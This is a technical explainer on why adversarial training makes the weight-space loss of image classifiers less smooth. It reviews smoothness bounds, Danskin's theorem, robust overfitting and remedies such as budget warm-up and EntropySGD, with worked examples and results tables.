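Liu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a single input $x=1$, a single weight θ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. The loss falls as θ decreases, so ordinary training would push θ down without limit. The loss is smooth, with a slope of ½ at θ = 0 and a second derivative that never exceeds ¼.

An attacker who can change $x$ by up to ε wants $\theta x$ to be as large as possible. If θ is positive, the worst input is $1+\varepsilon$, and if θ is negative, it is $1-\varepsilon$. The adversarial loss is therefore

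$$\log\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

The slope of the adversarial loss at θ = 0 is $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ on the left and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on the right. With ε = 0.6, these slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is continuous there, but its slope jumps because the worst input switches from 0.4 to 1.6 as θ passes zero.

With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions and the best weight is θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. At θ = −1, for example, the adversarial loss is 0.80, compared with log 2 ≈ 0.69 at θ = 0.

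Liu et al. proved that setting every weight to zero also minimizes the adversarial loss of linear classifiers with three or more classes when the budget is large enough. Suppose the budget lets the attacker replace the input with all zeros, which in the one-weight example is possible once ε reaches 1. A linear classifier without bias terms then gives each of the $K$ classes a logit of zero, so its adversarial loss is at least $\log K$ whatever its weights are. Setting every weight to zero gives exactly $\log K$. This is an extreme case, because ordinary image budgets are far too small to turn a photograph into a blank image.

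Away from the kink, a larger budget can make the loss either more or less curved. Raising ε from 0 to 0.6 lowers the second derivative from 0.197 to 0.038 at θ = −1, but raises it from 0.00005 to 0.003 at θ = −10. Liu's team proved that curvature always increases with the budget in logistic regression, as long as the classifier still gets every attacked example right. But the proof fixes the norm of the weights at 1 before differentiating, which leaves out part of the attack's dependence on the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to the full adversarial loss in this example.

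### The general bound

For deep networks, there is no formula for the worst-case input, so Liu and colleagues derived a bound instead. They assumed that the plain loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $C_{\theta\theta}$ per unit change in the weights when the input is fixed, and by at most $C_{\theta x}$ per unit change in the input when the weights are fixed.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the worst-case versions of one image for the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The gradient of the adversarial loss is the gradient of the plain loss at the worst-case input, so the change in gradient between the two sets of weights is

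$$\nabla_\theta\ell(x_1,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta\ell(x_2,\theta_2).$$

Adding and subtracting $\nabla_\theta\ell(x_1,\theta_2)$ splits this into a change of weights at a fixed input and a change of input at fixed weights. Write $r$ for the distance between the two sets of weights. The change of weights then contributes at most $C_{\theta\theta}\,r$. The change of input contributes at most $C_{\theta x}\|x_1-x_2\|$, and two points within ε of the same image are at most 2ε apart. The gradient of the adversarial loss therefore changes by at most

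$$2\varepsilon\,C_{\theta x}+C_{\theta\theta}\,r.$$

The same bound holds for the average over a dataset.

As $\theta_1$ approaches $\theta_2$, the $C_{\theta\theta}$ term shrinks to zero, but $2\varepsilon C_{\theta x}$ stays the same, because the worst-case input can jump from one side of the budget to the other when the weights barely move. In the one-weight example, the gradient in $\theta$ at $\theta = 0$ is $x/2$, so $C_{\theta x}$ is ½ there and the constant term equals $\varepsilon$. The slope jumps by exactly $\varepsilon$, from 0.2 to 0.8 at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and from −0.1 to 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 1.2$.

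Attacks can add kinks to the loss, where its gradient jumps, but the loss is still continuous in the weights if the plain loss is Lipschitz in them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the worst inputs for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and suppose the adversarial loss is higher at $\theta_1$. At $\theta_2$, the plain loss of $x_1$ is no higher than that of $x_2$. The adversarial loss therefore rises from $\theta_2$ to $\theta_1$ by at most as much as the plain loss of $x_1$ does, and that rise is at most the plain loss's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the weights.

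ReLU networks don't satisfy these assumptions, because their loss has kinks as a function of the weights even without an attack. For these networks, Liu's team added two constants to the bound to cover the jumps in the gradient at those kinks. The question for a ReLU network is then how much roughness the attack adds.

### Does the bound prove that the loss has kinks?

In 2021, Kanai and colleagues objected that an upper bound with a constant term doesn't prove anything is non-smooth. The inequality would also hold for a perfectly smooth function whose gradient never jumps. They argued that Liu's team had ignored the fact that the attack depends on the weights. If the worst-case input moves by at most $C$ per unit change in the weights, the derivation above limits the change in gradient to

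$$(C_{\theta\theta}+C\,C_{\theta x})\,r.$$

The constant term has disappeared, and the adversarial loss is smooth.

The objection is right about the inequality but unfair to the 2020 paper as a whole. Liu and colleagues state that the worst-case input depends on the weights, and they identify the non-smooth points as those where this input changes abruptly. Their one-weight example contains a real jump. They also describe the bound as tight in the worst case, when the two worst-case inputs are the full 2ε apart. Both teams agree that kinks can occur, and Kanai's team adds an account of where to expect them.

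Liu's team also tested how attacks change with the weights of a trained network. They shifted the weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, attacked each version and compared the two perturbations. The perturbations stayed very similar when the shift was in a random direction, but along the direction of highest curvature in the weights they quickly became less similar, and robust accuracy fell sharply. The attack therefore changes fast along a few high-curvature directions in weight space, although the experiment doesn't show whether that change is discontinuous or just rapid.

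### Linear classifiers and the choice of norm

A two-class linear classifier is simple enough to show exactly when the attack jumps. With correct label +1 and weight vector θ, the attacker wants to make $\theta\cdot(x+\delta)$ as small as possible. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points directly against the weights:

$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}.$$

The perturbation changes direction with the weights. It moves by at most $\varepsilon/\|\theta\|_2$ per unit change in the weights, so the adversarial loss is smooth in any region bounded away from θ = 0. Near zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse both their direction and the perturbation's.

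Under an L∞ budget, the best perturbation is the FGSM step, which here is $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$. It stays the same in any region where no weight changes sign, so the adversarial loss there has the same smoothness constant as the plain loss, $C_{\theta\theta}$. When a weight changes sign, its pixel's perturbation jumps by 2ε.

The weight vectors (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) are 0.02 apart. With ε = 0.1, moving from the first to the second changes the L2 perturbation from about (−0.1, −0.001) to about (−0.1, 0.001), a distance of 0.002. The L∞ perturbation changes from (−0.1, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1), a distance of 0.2, which is a hundred times as far. Replacing 0.01 with 0.0001 would make the L2 change a hundred times smaller, while the L∞ change would still be 0.2.

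The input $x=(1,0)$, where the second pixel carries no information, illustrates the effect on training. Under L∞, the slope of the adversarial loss in the second weight is about 0.029 when that weight is 0.01 and −0.029 when it is −0.01. Gradient descent would push the weight towards zero at almost full strength from either side and could keep overshooting. Under L2, the slopes at the same two points are about 0.0003 and −0.0003, so the push fades as the weight approaches zero.

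The kink probably matters for training here, because the best value of the second weight is exactly at the kink. Kanai's team found the same pattern with 100 random points in two dimensions, labelled by the sign of the first coordinate. The second coordinate didn't help classification and gave the attacker something to exploit, so the best second weight was zero. Images may well have many pixels like this, for example near the borders, although a deep network doesn't have a single weight for each pixel.

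The formula for the adversarial loss of a linear classifier covers all the norms at once:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*}\big),$$

where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1. The norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of the weights for an L2 budget, and the sum of their absolute values for an L∞ budget. For an L1 budget, which limits the total change over all pixels, it is the largest absolute weight. The rest of the formula is smooth, so every kink comes from this norm.

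| Budget | Worst perturbation of a linear classifier | Where the adversarial loss has a kink |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Length ε, directly against the weights | Where all the weights are zero |
| L∞ | Every pixel by ε, against the sign of its weight | Where any weight is zero |
| L1 | The whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight | Where two weights tie for the largest absolute value |

With an L1 budget of 0.1, changing the weights from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) moves the whole perturbation from the first pixel to the second.

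Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations*, found kinks in the same places for linear regression in two dimensions. They also considered training on three kinds of attack at once. The average of the three adversarial losses has a kink wherever any one of them does, so it is the least smooth. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next when networks trained on several kinds of attack. This fits the analysis, but the three attacks also pull the weights in different directions, which could cause fluctuations without any kinks.

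### Deep networks

The worst-case input of a deep network has no formula, but it is possible to work out how it moves when the weights change slightly. Suppose the worst-case input $x'$ lies strictly inside the budget, as it did in the earlier example where the loss peaked four pixel levels away with a budget of eight. The gradient of the loss in the pixels is then zero at $x'$. A small change in the weights makes that gradient slightly nonzero, and $x'$ has to move to a nearby point where it is zero again. The implicit function theorem gives the rate at which it moves:

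$$\frac{dx'}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla_x^2\ell\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_x\ell.$$

The matrix $\nabla_\theta\nabla_x\ell$ records how much the pixel gradient changes with the weights, and its norm is at most $C_{\theta x}$. The inverse Hessian records how far the input must move to cancel that change. At a sharp peak, a tiny move is enough, while at a broad peak the input must go further. If every eigenvalue of the input Hessian is −c or lower, for some positive number $c$, the worst-case input moves by at most $C_{\theta x}/c$ per unit change in the weights. Putting this rate into the earlier inequality, Kanai and colleagues concluded that the adversarial loss is locally smooth, with constant

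$$C_{\theta\theta}+\frac{C_{\theta x}^2}{c}.$$

Xiao and colleagues derived a constant of the same form by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning it bends downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

This result doesn't apply to ReLU networks. Wherever the input Hessian of their cross-entropy loss exists, it has the form $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$ given earlier, which has no negative eigenvalues. The loss can therefore have a maximum inside the budget only at a kink or on a plateau, and the theorem covers neither.

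If the worst-case input is on the edge of the budget, the loss may still be rising there, so the pixel gradient may not be zero. Under an L2 budget, the permitted inputs form a ball, and the gradient at the worst-case point points straight out of it. Kanai's team applied the implicit function theorem to this condition and obtained the same expression for the smoothness constant, but with a different $c$. The new $c$ comes from a larger matrix that includes the curvature of both the loss and the ball's surface. The surface's curvature helps because moving the input sideways along the surface also moves it back, against the direction in which the loss was rising. This keeps the worst-case input in place even if the loss is linear in the input, which is why the L2 attack on a linear classifier changes direction continuously as the weights change.

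An L∞ budget has flat faces and sharp corners, so the argument fails on its edge. This failure doesn't prove that the adversarial loss has a kink there, for the same reason that Liu's bound doesn't. If the loss bends downwards in a pixel, the worst value of that pixel can move gradually across the budget instead of jumping. Kanai's team plotted the adversarial loss of a small model with the smooth Swish activation and found regions where it was smooth even under an L∞ budget, because the worst-case input was inside the budget, away from its edge.

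### When there are several maxima

The implicit function theorem describes how a single peak of the loss changes with the weights, but the adversarial loss is the height of whichever peak is highest. Suppose an image has two peaks within the budget, with losses of $1+2\theta$ and $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is one of the weights. Both losses are smooth in $\theta$, but their maximum has a slope of −1 for $\theta < 0$ and 2 for $\theta > 0$. The worst-case input jumps from one peak to the other at $\theta = 0$, however slowly each peak moves. This can happen under any norm, and Kanai and colleagues acknowledge it as a limit of their analysis.

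Nobody knows how often such ties occur in deep networks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, the final losses were very similar. If the restarts ended at different inputs, the loss must have peaks of nearly equal height, and small changes in the weights could easily change which one is highest.

Averaging over a dataset can hide these kinks. If the images have kinks at different weights, each adds only a small jump to the average gradient, and with enough images these jumps become a steady change. For example, the average of $|\theta-a|$ over all $a$ between −1 and 1 is $(\theta^2+1)/2$ for $\theta$ in that range, which has no kinks but has a second derivative of 1. The large eigenvalues that Liu's team measured in the weight-space Hessian could partly reflect such kinks. Averaging doesn't hide the kinks for a linear classifier under an L∞ budget, because every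 image has them at the same weights.

As the weights change, the input found by the training attack can also jump when the true worst-case input doesn't. Kanai's team suspected that PGD under an L∞ budget makes the loss less smooth because of the projection back into the budget. But that projection only clips each pixel value, and clipping is continuous. The sign function is the more likely cause, since it moves a pixel by a full step up or down however small the pixel's gradient is.

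### Does flattening the input make the weights harder to train?

Kanai and colleagues concluded from their formula that making the loss smoother in the input might make it less smooth in the weights, which could help explain why adversarial training is difficult. Defences that flatten the loss around images reduce the curvature $c$, and as $c$ shrinks, $C_{\theta\theta}+C_{\theta x}^2/c$ grows.

There are cases where this is exactly right. Let δ be the change to a single pixel, limited to between −ε and ε, and let the loss be

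$$\ell=1+\theta\delta-\tfrac{c}{2}\delta^2.$$

The gradient in the weight is δ, so $C_{\theta\theta}=0$ and $C_{\theta x}=1$. If $\delta=\theta/c$ is within the budget, the loss peaks there and the adversarial loss is $1+\theta^2/(2c)$. Its second derivative is $1/c$, which matches the formula. Once |θ| exceeds $c\varepsilon$, the worst-case input stays at the edge of the budget and the adversarial loss is a straight line.

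| Curvature $c$ in the pixel | Range of θ over which the worst input crosses the budget (ε = 0.1) | Second derivative of the adversarial loss in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.001 to 0.001 | 100 |
| 0 | Jumps at θ = 0 | Kink |

Flattening the loss as a function of the pixel makes the adversarial loss bend more sharply as a function of the weight. The slope rises from −0.1 to 0.1 in every row, but over a narrower range of weights when the loss is flatter in the pixel.

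However, this example keeps $C_{\theta x}$ at 1 while $c$ falls, and training needn't do that. If the middle term is $b\theta\delta$ instead of $\theta\delta$, then $C_{\theta x}=b$ and the second derivative is $b^2/c$. Halving $c$ alone doubles this derivative, but halving both $b$ and $c$ halves it. The slope of the loss in the pixel at the original image is $b\theta$, so a defence that reduces both slope and curvature, as adversarial training usually does, could make the loss smoother in both spaces. However, a small slope at the trained weights doesn't guarantee a small $C_{\theta x}$, because the slope could grow quickly as the weights change.

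The same kind of cancellation occurs in the L2 attack on a linear classifier, where the perturbation moves by at most $\varepsilon/\|\theta\|_2$ per unit change in the weights, however confident the classifier is. As confidence in an image grows, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shrinks, which by itself would let the worst-case input move more freely along the edge. But the sensitivity of that gradient to the weights, in the directions that matter for the attack, shrinks by the same factor.

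It is also unclear whether defences reduce $c$, which depends on the curvature in the *least* curved direction at the worst-case input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a few large eigenvalues fall at the original images, but most of the 3,072 eigenvalues there were already small before adversarial fine-tuning. If the same is true at worst-case inputs, $c$ is close to zero for ordinary networks too, and the bound is too loose to compare them with robust ones.

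The conflict is therefore possible but unproven for real networks. The constant is an upper limit, so it can increase without the loss becoming less smooth. The main experiments by Kanai's team tested a smoothing optimiser called EntropySGD, so they don't show whether flattening the input causes the problem. A direct test would flatten the input by different amounts and measure how quickly the worst-case input and the gradient change with the weights.

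### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

Adversarial training computes the weight gradient as if the attacked image were fixed, even though changing the weights would change the attack. The usual justification is a theorem John Danskin published in 1967. If there is only one worst-case input, the gradient of the adversarial loss equals the gradient of the plain loss at that input. The input's movement can be ignored because the input already maximizes the loss, so a tiny permitted move doesn't change the loss to first order.

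Now suppose there are several worst-case inputs with exactly the same loss. If the weights move in a direction $d$, the adversarial loss changes at the rate

$$\max_{x^*}\; d\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(x^*,\theta),$$

where the maximum is over all the worst-case inputs $x^*$. A step reduces the adversarial loss only if it reduces the loss at every one of them. Mądry's team nevertheless stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any single worst-case input is a descent direction whenever the gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample, in which such a step raises the adversarial loss at any learning rate.

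When two inputs tie for the highest loss, a gradient step on one of them can raise the adversarial loss. Suppose the gradients with respect to the weights are (2, 1) at the first input and (−1, 1) at the second, and both losses are linear in the weights. A step of −0.1 times the first gradient changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss at the first input falls by 0.5, but the loss at the second rises by 0.1, so the adversarial loss rises by 0.1. Using the second gradient instead also raises the adversarial loss by 0.1, because the loss at the first input rises. Changing the weights by (0, −0.1), however, lowers both losses by 0.1.

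That better direction comes from averaging the gradients. One third of (2, 1) plus two thirds of (−1, 1) is (0, 1), the shortest weighted average of the two. Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), the method Latorre's team proposed, also combines gradients from several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which considers DDi for language tasks, describes it as looking for the best combination whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

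Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties cause the same problem at practical step sizes. If the second input's loss starts 0.01 below the first's, the worst-case input is unique, so Danskin's theorem applies and a small enough step against the gradient of the loss on that input lowers the adversarial loss. But the step in the example still raises the adversarial loss by 0.09, because the second input's loss overtakes the first's almost immediately.

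*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. In this version, even when several inputs tie for the worst case, the gradient at any of them is a subgradient of the adversarial loss. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line that touches a convex function and never goes above it. Individual subgradient steps can raise the loss, but the method still approaches the minimum if the steps shrink suitably. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so this guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

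The theorem also requires a true worst-case input, and PGD provides only an approximate one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, though adversarial training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a zero gradient, which stops training, and that networks with ReLUs need a more general version of the theorem. Mądry's team argued that even when PGD is imperfect, if it finds the highest loss in some smaller part of the budget, the theorem applies to that part, so the step makes progress against the example PGD found. The step may still raise the loss elsewhere in the budget.

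Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's values), DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training. But PGD gave better results in networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the team wrote that current theory can't explain why.

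## How does a less smooth adversarial loss affect training, and what helps?

On a smooth loss, the gradient shrinks as the weights approach a minimum, so the training steps shrink too. If the minimum is at a kink, the gradient can stay large all the way to it. The earlier one-weight example with a budget of 1.2 has its minimum at θ = 0, where the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step from just above zero lands at about −0.11, and the weight needs about eleven steps to return to zero. A lower learning rate keeps the weight closer to zero, but the slope's magnitude never falls below 0.1.

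### How large the gradients can stay

Liu and colleagues used their smoothness bound to work out what gradient descent can guarantee when the loss has kinks. Let $G$ be the norm of the adversarial loss's gradient in the weights at a given training step. On a smooth loss, with suitable learning rates, the average of $G^2$ over a long run approaches zero. With kinks, their proof shows only that the long-run average of

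$$\tfrac12G^2-2\varepsilon C_{\theta x}\,G$$

is at most zero. The first term comes from the progress made by stepping against the gradient, and the second is the most that jumps in the gradient can undo. If $G$ equals $4\varepsilon C_{\theta x}$ at every step, the two terms cancel, so the gradient need never shrink below that level.

The paper claims that, for $k\ge2$, the probability that $G$ exceeds $k\varepsilon C_{\theta x}$ late in training is below $4/(k^2-2k+4)$. This bound is 1 at $k=2$, which is trivial, and one third at $k=4$. But the last line of the proof contains an algebra mistake. Rearranging the line before it gives $4/(k-2)^2$, which is still 1 at $k=4$ and falls to 0.25 at $k=6$, where the printed formula gives 0.14.

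The corrected bound still gets weaker as the budget grows. If a certain gradient size corresponds to $k=10$, the bound on exceeding it is about 6%. Doubling the budget makes the same size correspond to $k=5$, and the bound rises to 44%. The bound is also approximate, because the proof ignores how random batches lengthen the average step. It allows for large gradients but doesn't prove that they occur.

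### Slow starts and restless endings

Liu's team tracked the gradients of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 during the first and last 2,000 batches of training. At the start, larger adversarial budgets gave smaller gradients. The weights moved away from their initial values more slowly, and the training error took longer to fall.

The paper connects this slow start to its result for linear classifiers, where a large enough budget makes zero weights optimal. Deep networks usually start with small weights, so they begin close to a network that ignores its input. In the worst case, every ReLU in a layer outputs zero for every training image. No gradient then reaches the earlier layers, and the network produces the same output for every image. This usually happened in narrow networks with large budgets.

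At the end of training, the pattern reversed. Gradients nearly vanished in ordinary training but stayed larger in adversarial training, especially at larger budgets. This fits the theory, but something other than kinks could also explain it. The team measured gradients on small batches, and these can stay large even at a smooth minimum if the gradients for individual images point in different directions. Networks trained with large budgets fit their training images less well, so their gradients for individual images are probably larger.

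The 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight-space Hessian also grew with the budget, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Liu and colleagues divided them by the average loss at random weights to rule out a difference in scale, but on CIFAR-10 that average was about 2.30 at every budget, so the division barely changed the comparison. The check also doesn't rule out softmax saturation, which would give a confident ordinary network small eigenvalues whether or not attacks add kinks. The earlier experiment, in which attacks changed most along the sharpest weight direction, is better evidence that the attacks themselves contribute to the curvature.

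### A proof for logistic regression

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, derived the weight-space Hessian exactly for a two-class linear classifier under an L2 budget. Let $u=\theta/\|\theta\|$ be the direction of the weights, and $q$ the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class under attack. For one image $x$ with label $y$, the Hessian is

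$$\frac{q\,\varepsilon}{\|\theta\|}\,(I-uu^\top)\;+\;q(1-q)\,(yx-\varepsilon u)(yx-\varepsilon u)^\top.$$

The first term exists only because of the attack. When the weights θ change direction, the worst perturbation turns with them, which adds curvature in every direction perpendicular to θ. For the image (2, 0) with label +1 and weights (1, 0), the curvature with respect to the second weight is zero without an attack, 0.09 at ε = 0.5 and 0.27 at ε = 1.

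The theorem evaluates this Hessian at weights where the gradient is zero for each training image separately. The second term then vanishes, and the largest eigenvalue is $\varepsilon/(2\|\theta\|)$, which is proportional to the budget $\varepsilon$ for a fixed weight norm. But a zero gradient requires $yx=\varepsilon u$ for every image, so all the images would need a length of exactly $\varepsilon$. No useful dataset meets this condition, because the attacker could reduce every image to zero and the classifier could do no better than chance.

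The general formula supports the more realistic claim that, with the weights held fixed, curvature perpendicular to θ grows with the budget as long as the model still classifies the attacked image correctly. In experiments on the digits 0 and 1, Yamada's team found that the largest eigenvalues rose almost in proportion to the budget, while random noise of the same size sharpened the loss much less. The sharpening did not visibly harm generalisation in these experiments, since accuracy under L2 attack was at least as high on test images as on training images at every budget.

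For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger L∞ budgets came with a larger gap. The table shows each network's accuracy under PGD at the budget it was trained with.

| Budget | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 5.1 points |
| 4/255 | 81.9% | 69.7% | 12.2 points |
| 8/255 | 63.8% | 51.0% | 12.8 points |
| 12/255 | 50.8% | 36.7% | 14.1 points |
| 16/255 | 47.6% | 25.6% | 22.0 points |

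The weight landscape also became sharper as the budget grew, but a larger budget makes the task harder, so the table doesn't show that sharpness caused the gap.

### How kinks could widen the gap between training and test

During adversarial training, the adversarial loss often starts to rise on test data while it is still falling on training data, a problem called robust overfitting. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* that kinks in this loss contribute to the problem. They used uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single training example.

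Suppose two training runs start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order, but their datasets of $n$ examples differ in only one. If the final networks' losses on any input differ by at most $s$ on average, the expected gap between test loss and training loss is at most $s$.

Suppose the loss is convex in the weights with Lipschitz constant $L$, and the learning rate is a small constant $\alpha$. The runs draw the differing example about once every $n$ steps, and that step can move them apart by up to $2\alpha L$. On a shared example, a smooth convex loss never moves them further apart, but a kink can. With the loss |θ| and a learning rate of 0.01, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 step to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. In general, each shared example can add up to $\alpha\eta$, where $\eta=2\varepsilon C_{\theta x}$ is the constant term from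 the smoothness bound. After $T$ steps, the gap is at most

$$L\alpha T\left(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\right).$$

More data shrinks only the second term. With $L=1$, $\alpha T=100$ and 50,000 images, the second term adds 0.004 to the bound. A kink term of only $\eta=0.001$ adds 0.1, and this would stay at 0.1 with ten times as many images.

Xiao's team also proved that for some convex functions with kinks, the distance between the runs grows at least in proportion to $\eta\sqrt T$. The extra term is therefore not just the result of a loose proof, though these functions may not resemble the loss of a real network.

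The analysis supports stopping training early, because longer training lets the runs drift apart even as it reduces the training loss. The best stopping time in the combined bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}$, and with the numbers above, the kink term makes it about five times shorter. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap without weakening the bound on the training loss.

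However, a deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights. Xiao and colleagues give a version of the bound for non-convex losses, but it grows in proportion to $T$ even though the learning rate keeps falling, so it soon exceeds the largest possible loss.

The analysis also fits the timing of overfitting poorly. In the main experiments, the learning rate was 0.1 for the first 100 passes through the data, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The gap in the convex bound grows with the sum of the learning rates, and about 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 passes, but robust test accuracy only began to fall around the hundredth pass. The analysis is therefore better at explaining why a larger perturbation budget might increase overfitting than at explaining when overfitting starts. In runs with a fixed learning rate, robust test accuracy did fall faster at larger budgets, as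 the bound suggests.

### Raising the budget gradually

The constant term in the smoothness bound is proportional to the perturbation budget ε, so an obvious remedy is to start training with a small ε. Liu and colleagues increased ε from zero, either linearly or along a cosine curve, reaching the full 8/255 halfway through training on CIFAR-10.

They also combined this warm-up with periodic scheduling, which splits 200 passes through the data into three periods. The learning rate and budget restart with each period, and the final classifier averages the predictions of the networks saved at the end of each. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18. The last column uses AutoAttack's PGD with the logit-ratio loss.

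| Budget during training | Networks averaged | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack's PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 81.4% | 45.0% | 43.4% |
| Cosine warm-up | 1 | 81.6% | 46.1% | 44.2% |
| Linear warm-up | 1 | 81.5% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Constant | 3 | 79.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Cosine warm-up | 3 | 80.1% | 51.4% | 49.5% |
| Linear warm-up | 3 | 79.7% | 51.4% | 49.3% |

The full method gained 6.4 points under ten-step PGD, but 6.0 of those came from periodic training and averaging with a constant budget. Warm-up added the other 0.4. When used with a single network, warm-up added 1.1 to 1.5 points. The 6.0 points may not come entirely from averaging, because restarting the learning rate also changes training. The average also includes a network saved after 100 passes, which may have suffered less from robust overfitting than the single network tested after 200.

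On VGG, an older convolutional network, warm-up alone raised clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points but accuracy under PGD attacks by less than 0.2 points.

The best evidence that warming up the budget makes optimisation easier comes from small networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks failed to train at all with a constant L∞ budget of 0.4, but trained well with warm-up. Warm-up also worked over a wider range of learning rates, and warming up the learning rate instead did not give the same benefit. These results fit the slow start that Liu's team observed at large budgets. They are weaker evidence about kinks near the end of training, because by then the budget, and therefore the adversarial loss, is the same as without warm-up.

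Budget warm-up is a simple form of curriculum training, which starts with easy examples and gradually makes them harder. A trainer could instead increase the number of attack steps. If PGD starts at the original image and moves each pixel by two levels per step, four steps can change a pixel by at most eight levels. Adding steps therefore also raises the effective budget until the attack can reach the edge of the full budget. Beyond that point, more steps only make the search more thorough, and the smoothness bound gives no reason to expect a rougher loss.

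### EntropySGD

Another approach is to smooth the training objective itself. Kanai and colleagues tried EntropySGD, an existing optimiser that replaces the loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$ with

$$-\log\int \exp\!\Big(-\mathcal L(\theta')-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\Big)\,d\theta'.$$

The integral covers all weights θ′ but gives most influence to those close to θ with a low loss. ρ controls how quickly this influence fades with distance from θ. The gradient of the new objective is ρ times the difference between θ and the average of these nearby weights, so each update moves θ towards that average. The optimiser estimates the average with an inner loop, which ran for 20 or 30 steps in these experiments.

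Kanai et al. proved that the new objective has a Lipschitz gradient on any bounded set of weights, even if the original loss has kinks. For example, smoothing |θ| with ρ = 1 replaces the kink at zero with a curve whose second derivative there is about 0.53.

On CIFAR-10, EntropySGD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2%, and a WideResNet's from 51.9% to 53.3%. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the gains are small but probably real. Under PGD, accuracy rose by 6.0 points on SVHN and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate harmful changes to its weights, reached 49.9% under AutoAttack with the ResNet-18. Adding EntropySGD raised this to 50.5%, though the combination brought no gain on CIFAR-100.

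It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from removing kinks. Networks learned faster with EntropySGD, which suggests easier optimisation. But they finished with lower accuracy on attacked training images and higher accuracy on attacked test images, which is typical of regularisation. Smoothness could still explain both, since the stability analysis predicts a smaller gap between training and test accuracy when the loss has fewer or smaller kinks. However, EntropySGD also favours wide regions of low loss, and would do so even if the adversarial loss had no kinks. The team also chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on attacked test images, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic.

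### Sparse attacks

A sparse attack may change only a few pixels, but it may change each by any amount. The number of changed pixels is the L0 norm of the perturbation. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied one-step training against such attacks on CIFAR-10. The resulting network had 0.0% accuracy under a strong ensemble of sparse attacks that could change 20 pixels.

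This failure differs from the collapse of FGSM training because the one-step attack changes the wrong pixels, rather than changing the right ones by the wrong amount. Shrinking the one-step perturbations to between 10% and 80% of their original size never lowered accuracy below 69%, although the strong attacks fooled the network on every image. Methods that adjust the step size therefore don't solve the problem.

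Zhong and colleagues argue that sparse attacks make the adversarial loss less smooth in the weights because the worst perturbation can move much further. A small change in the weights can make the attacker choose a completely different set of pixels. If each set has 20 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the two perturbations can be about 11 apart in L2 distance, compared with at most 3.5 for two perturbations within the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The permitted sparse perturbations also don't form a convex set, since the midpoint between two different 20-pixel changes can alter 40 pixels.

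Weight-space Hessian eigenvalues were larger for sparse attacks than for the usual L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel. The distance between perturbations doesn't fully explain this, because two one-pixel changes are at most about 2.4 apart in L2. The comparison is also uneven, because only the sparse training had collapsed and the L∞ network was trained with GradAlign's smoothness penalty. The collapse could therefore have caused some of the roughness.

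Their remedy combines soft labels with a trade-off loss. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a set of probabilities, such as a running average of the network's past predictions. The trade-off loss is a weighted average of the clean loss and the adversarial loss. In their theory, soft labels lower the bound on how fast the loss can change, but only the trade-off loss lowers the bound on jumps in the loss's gradient. This second bound is loose because it still allows jumps when the adversarial loss has zero weight, even though the remaining clean loss is smooth.

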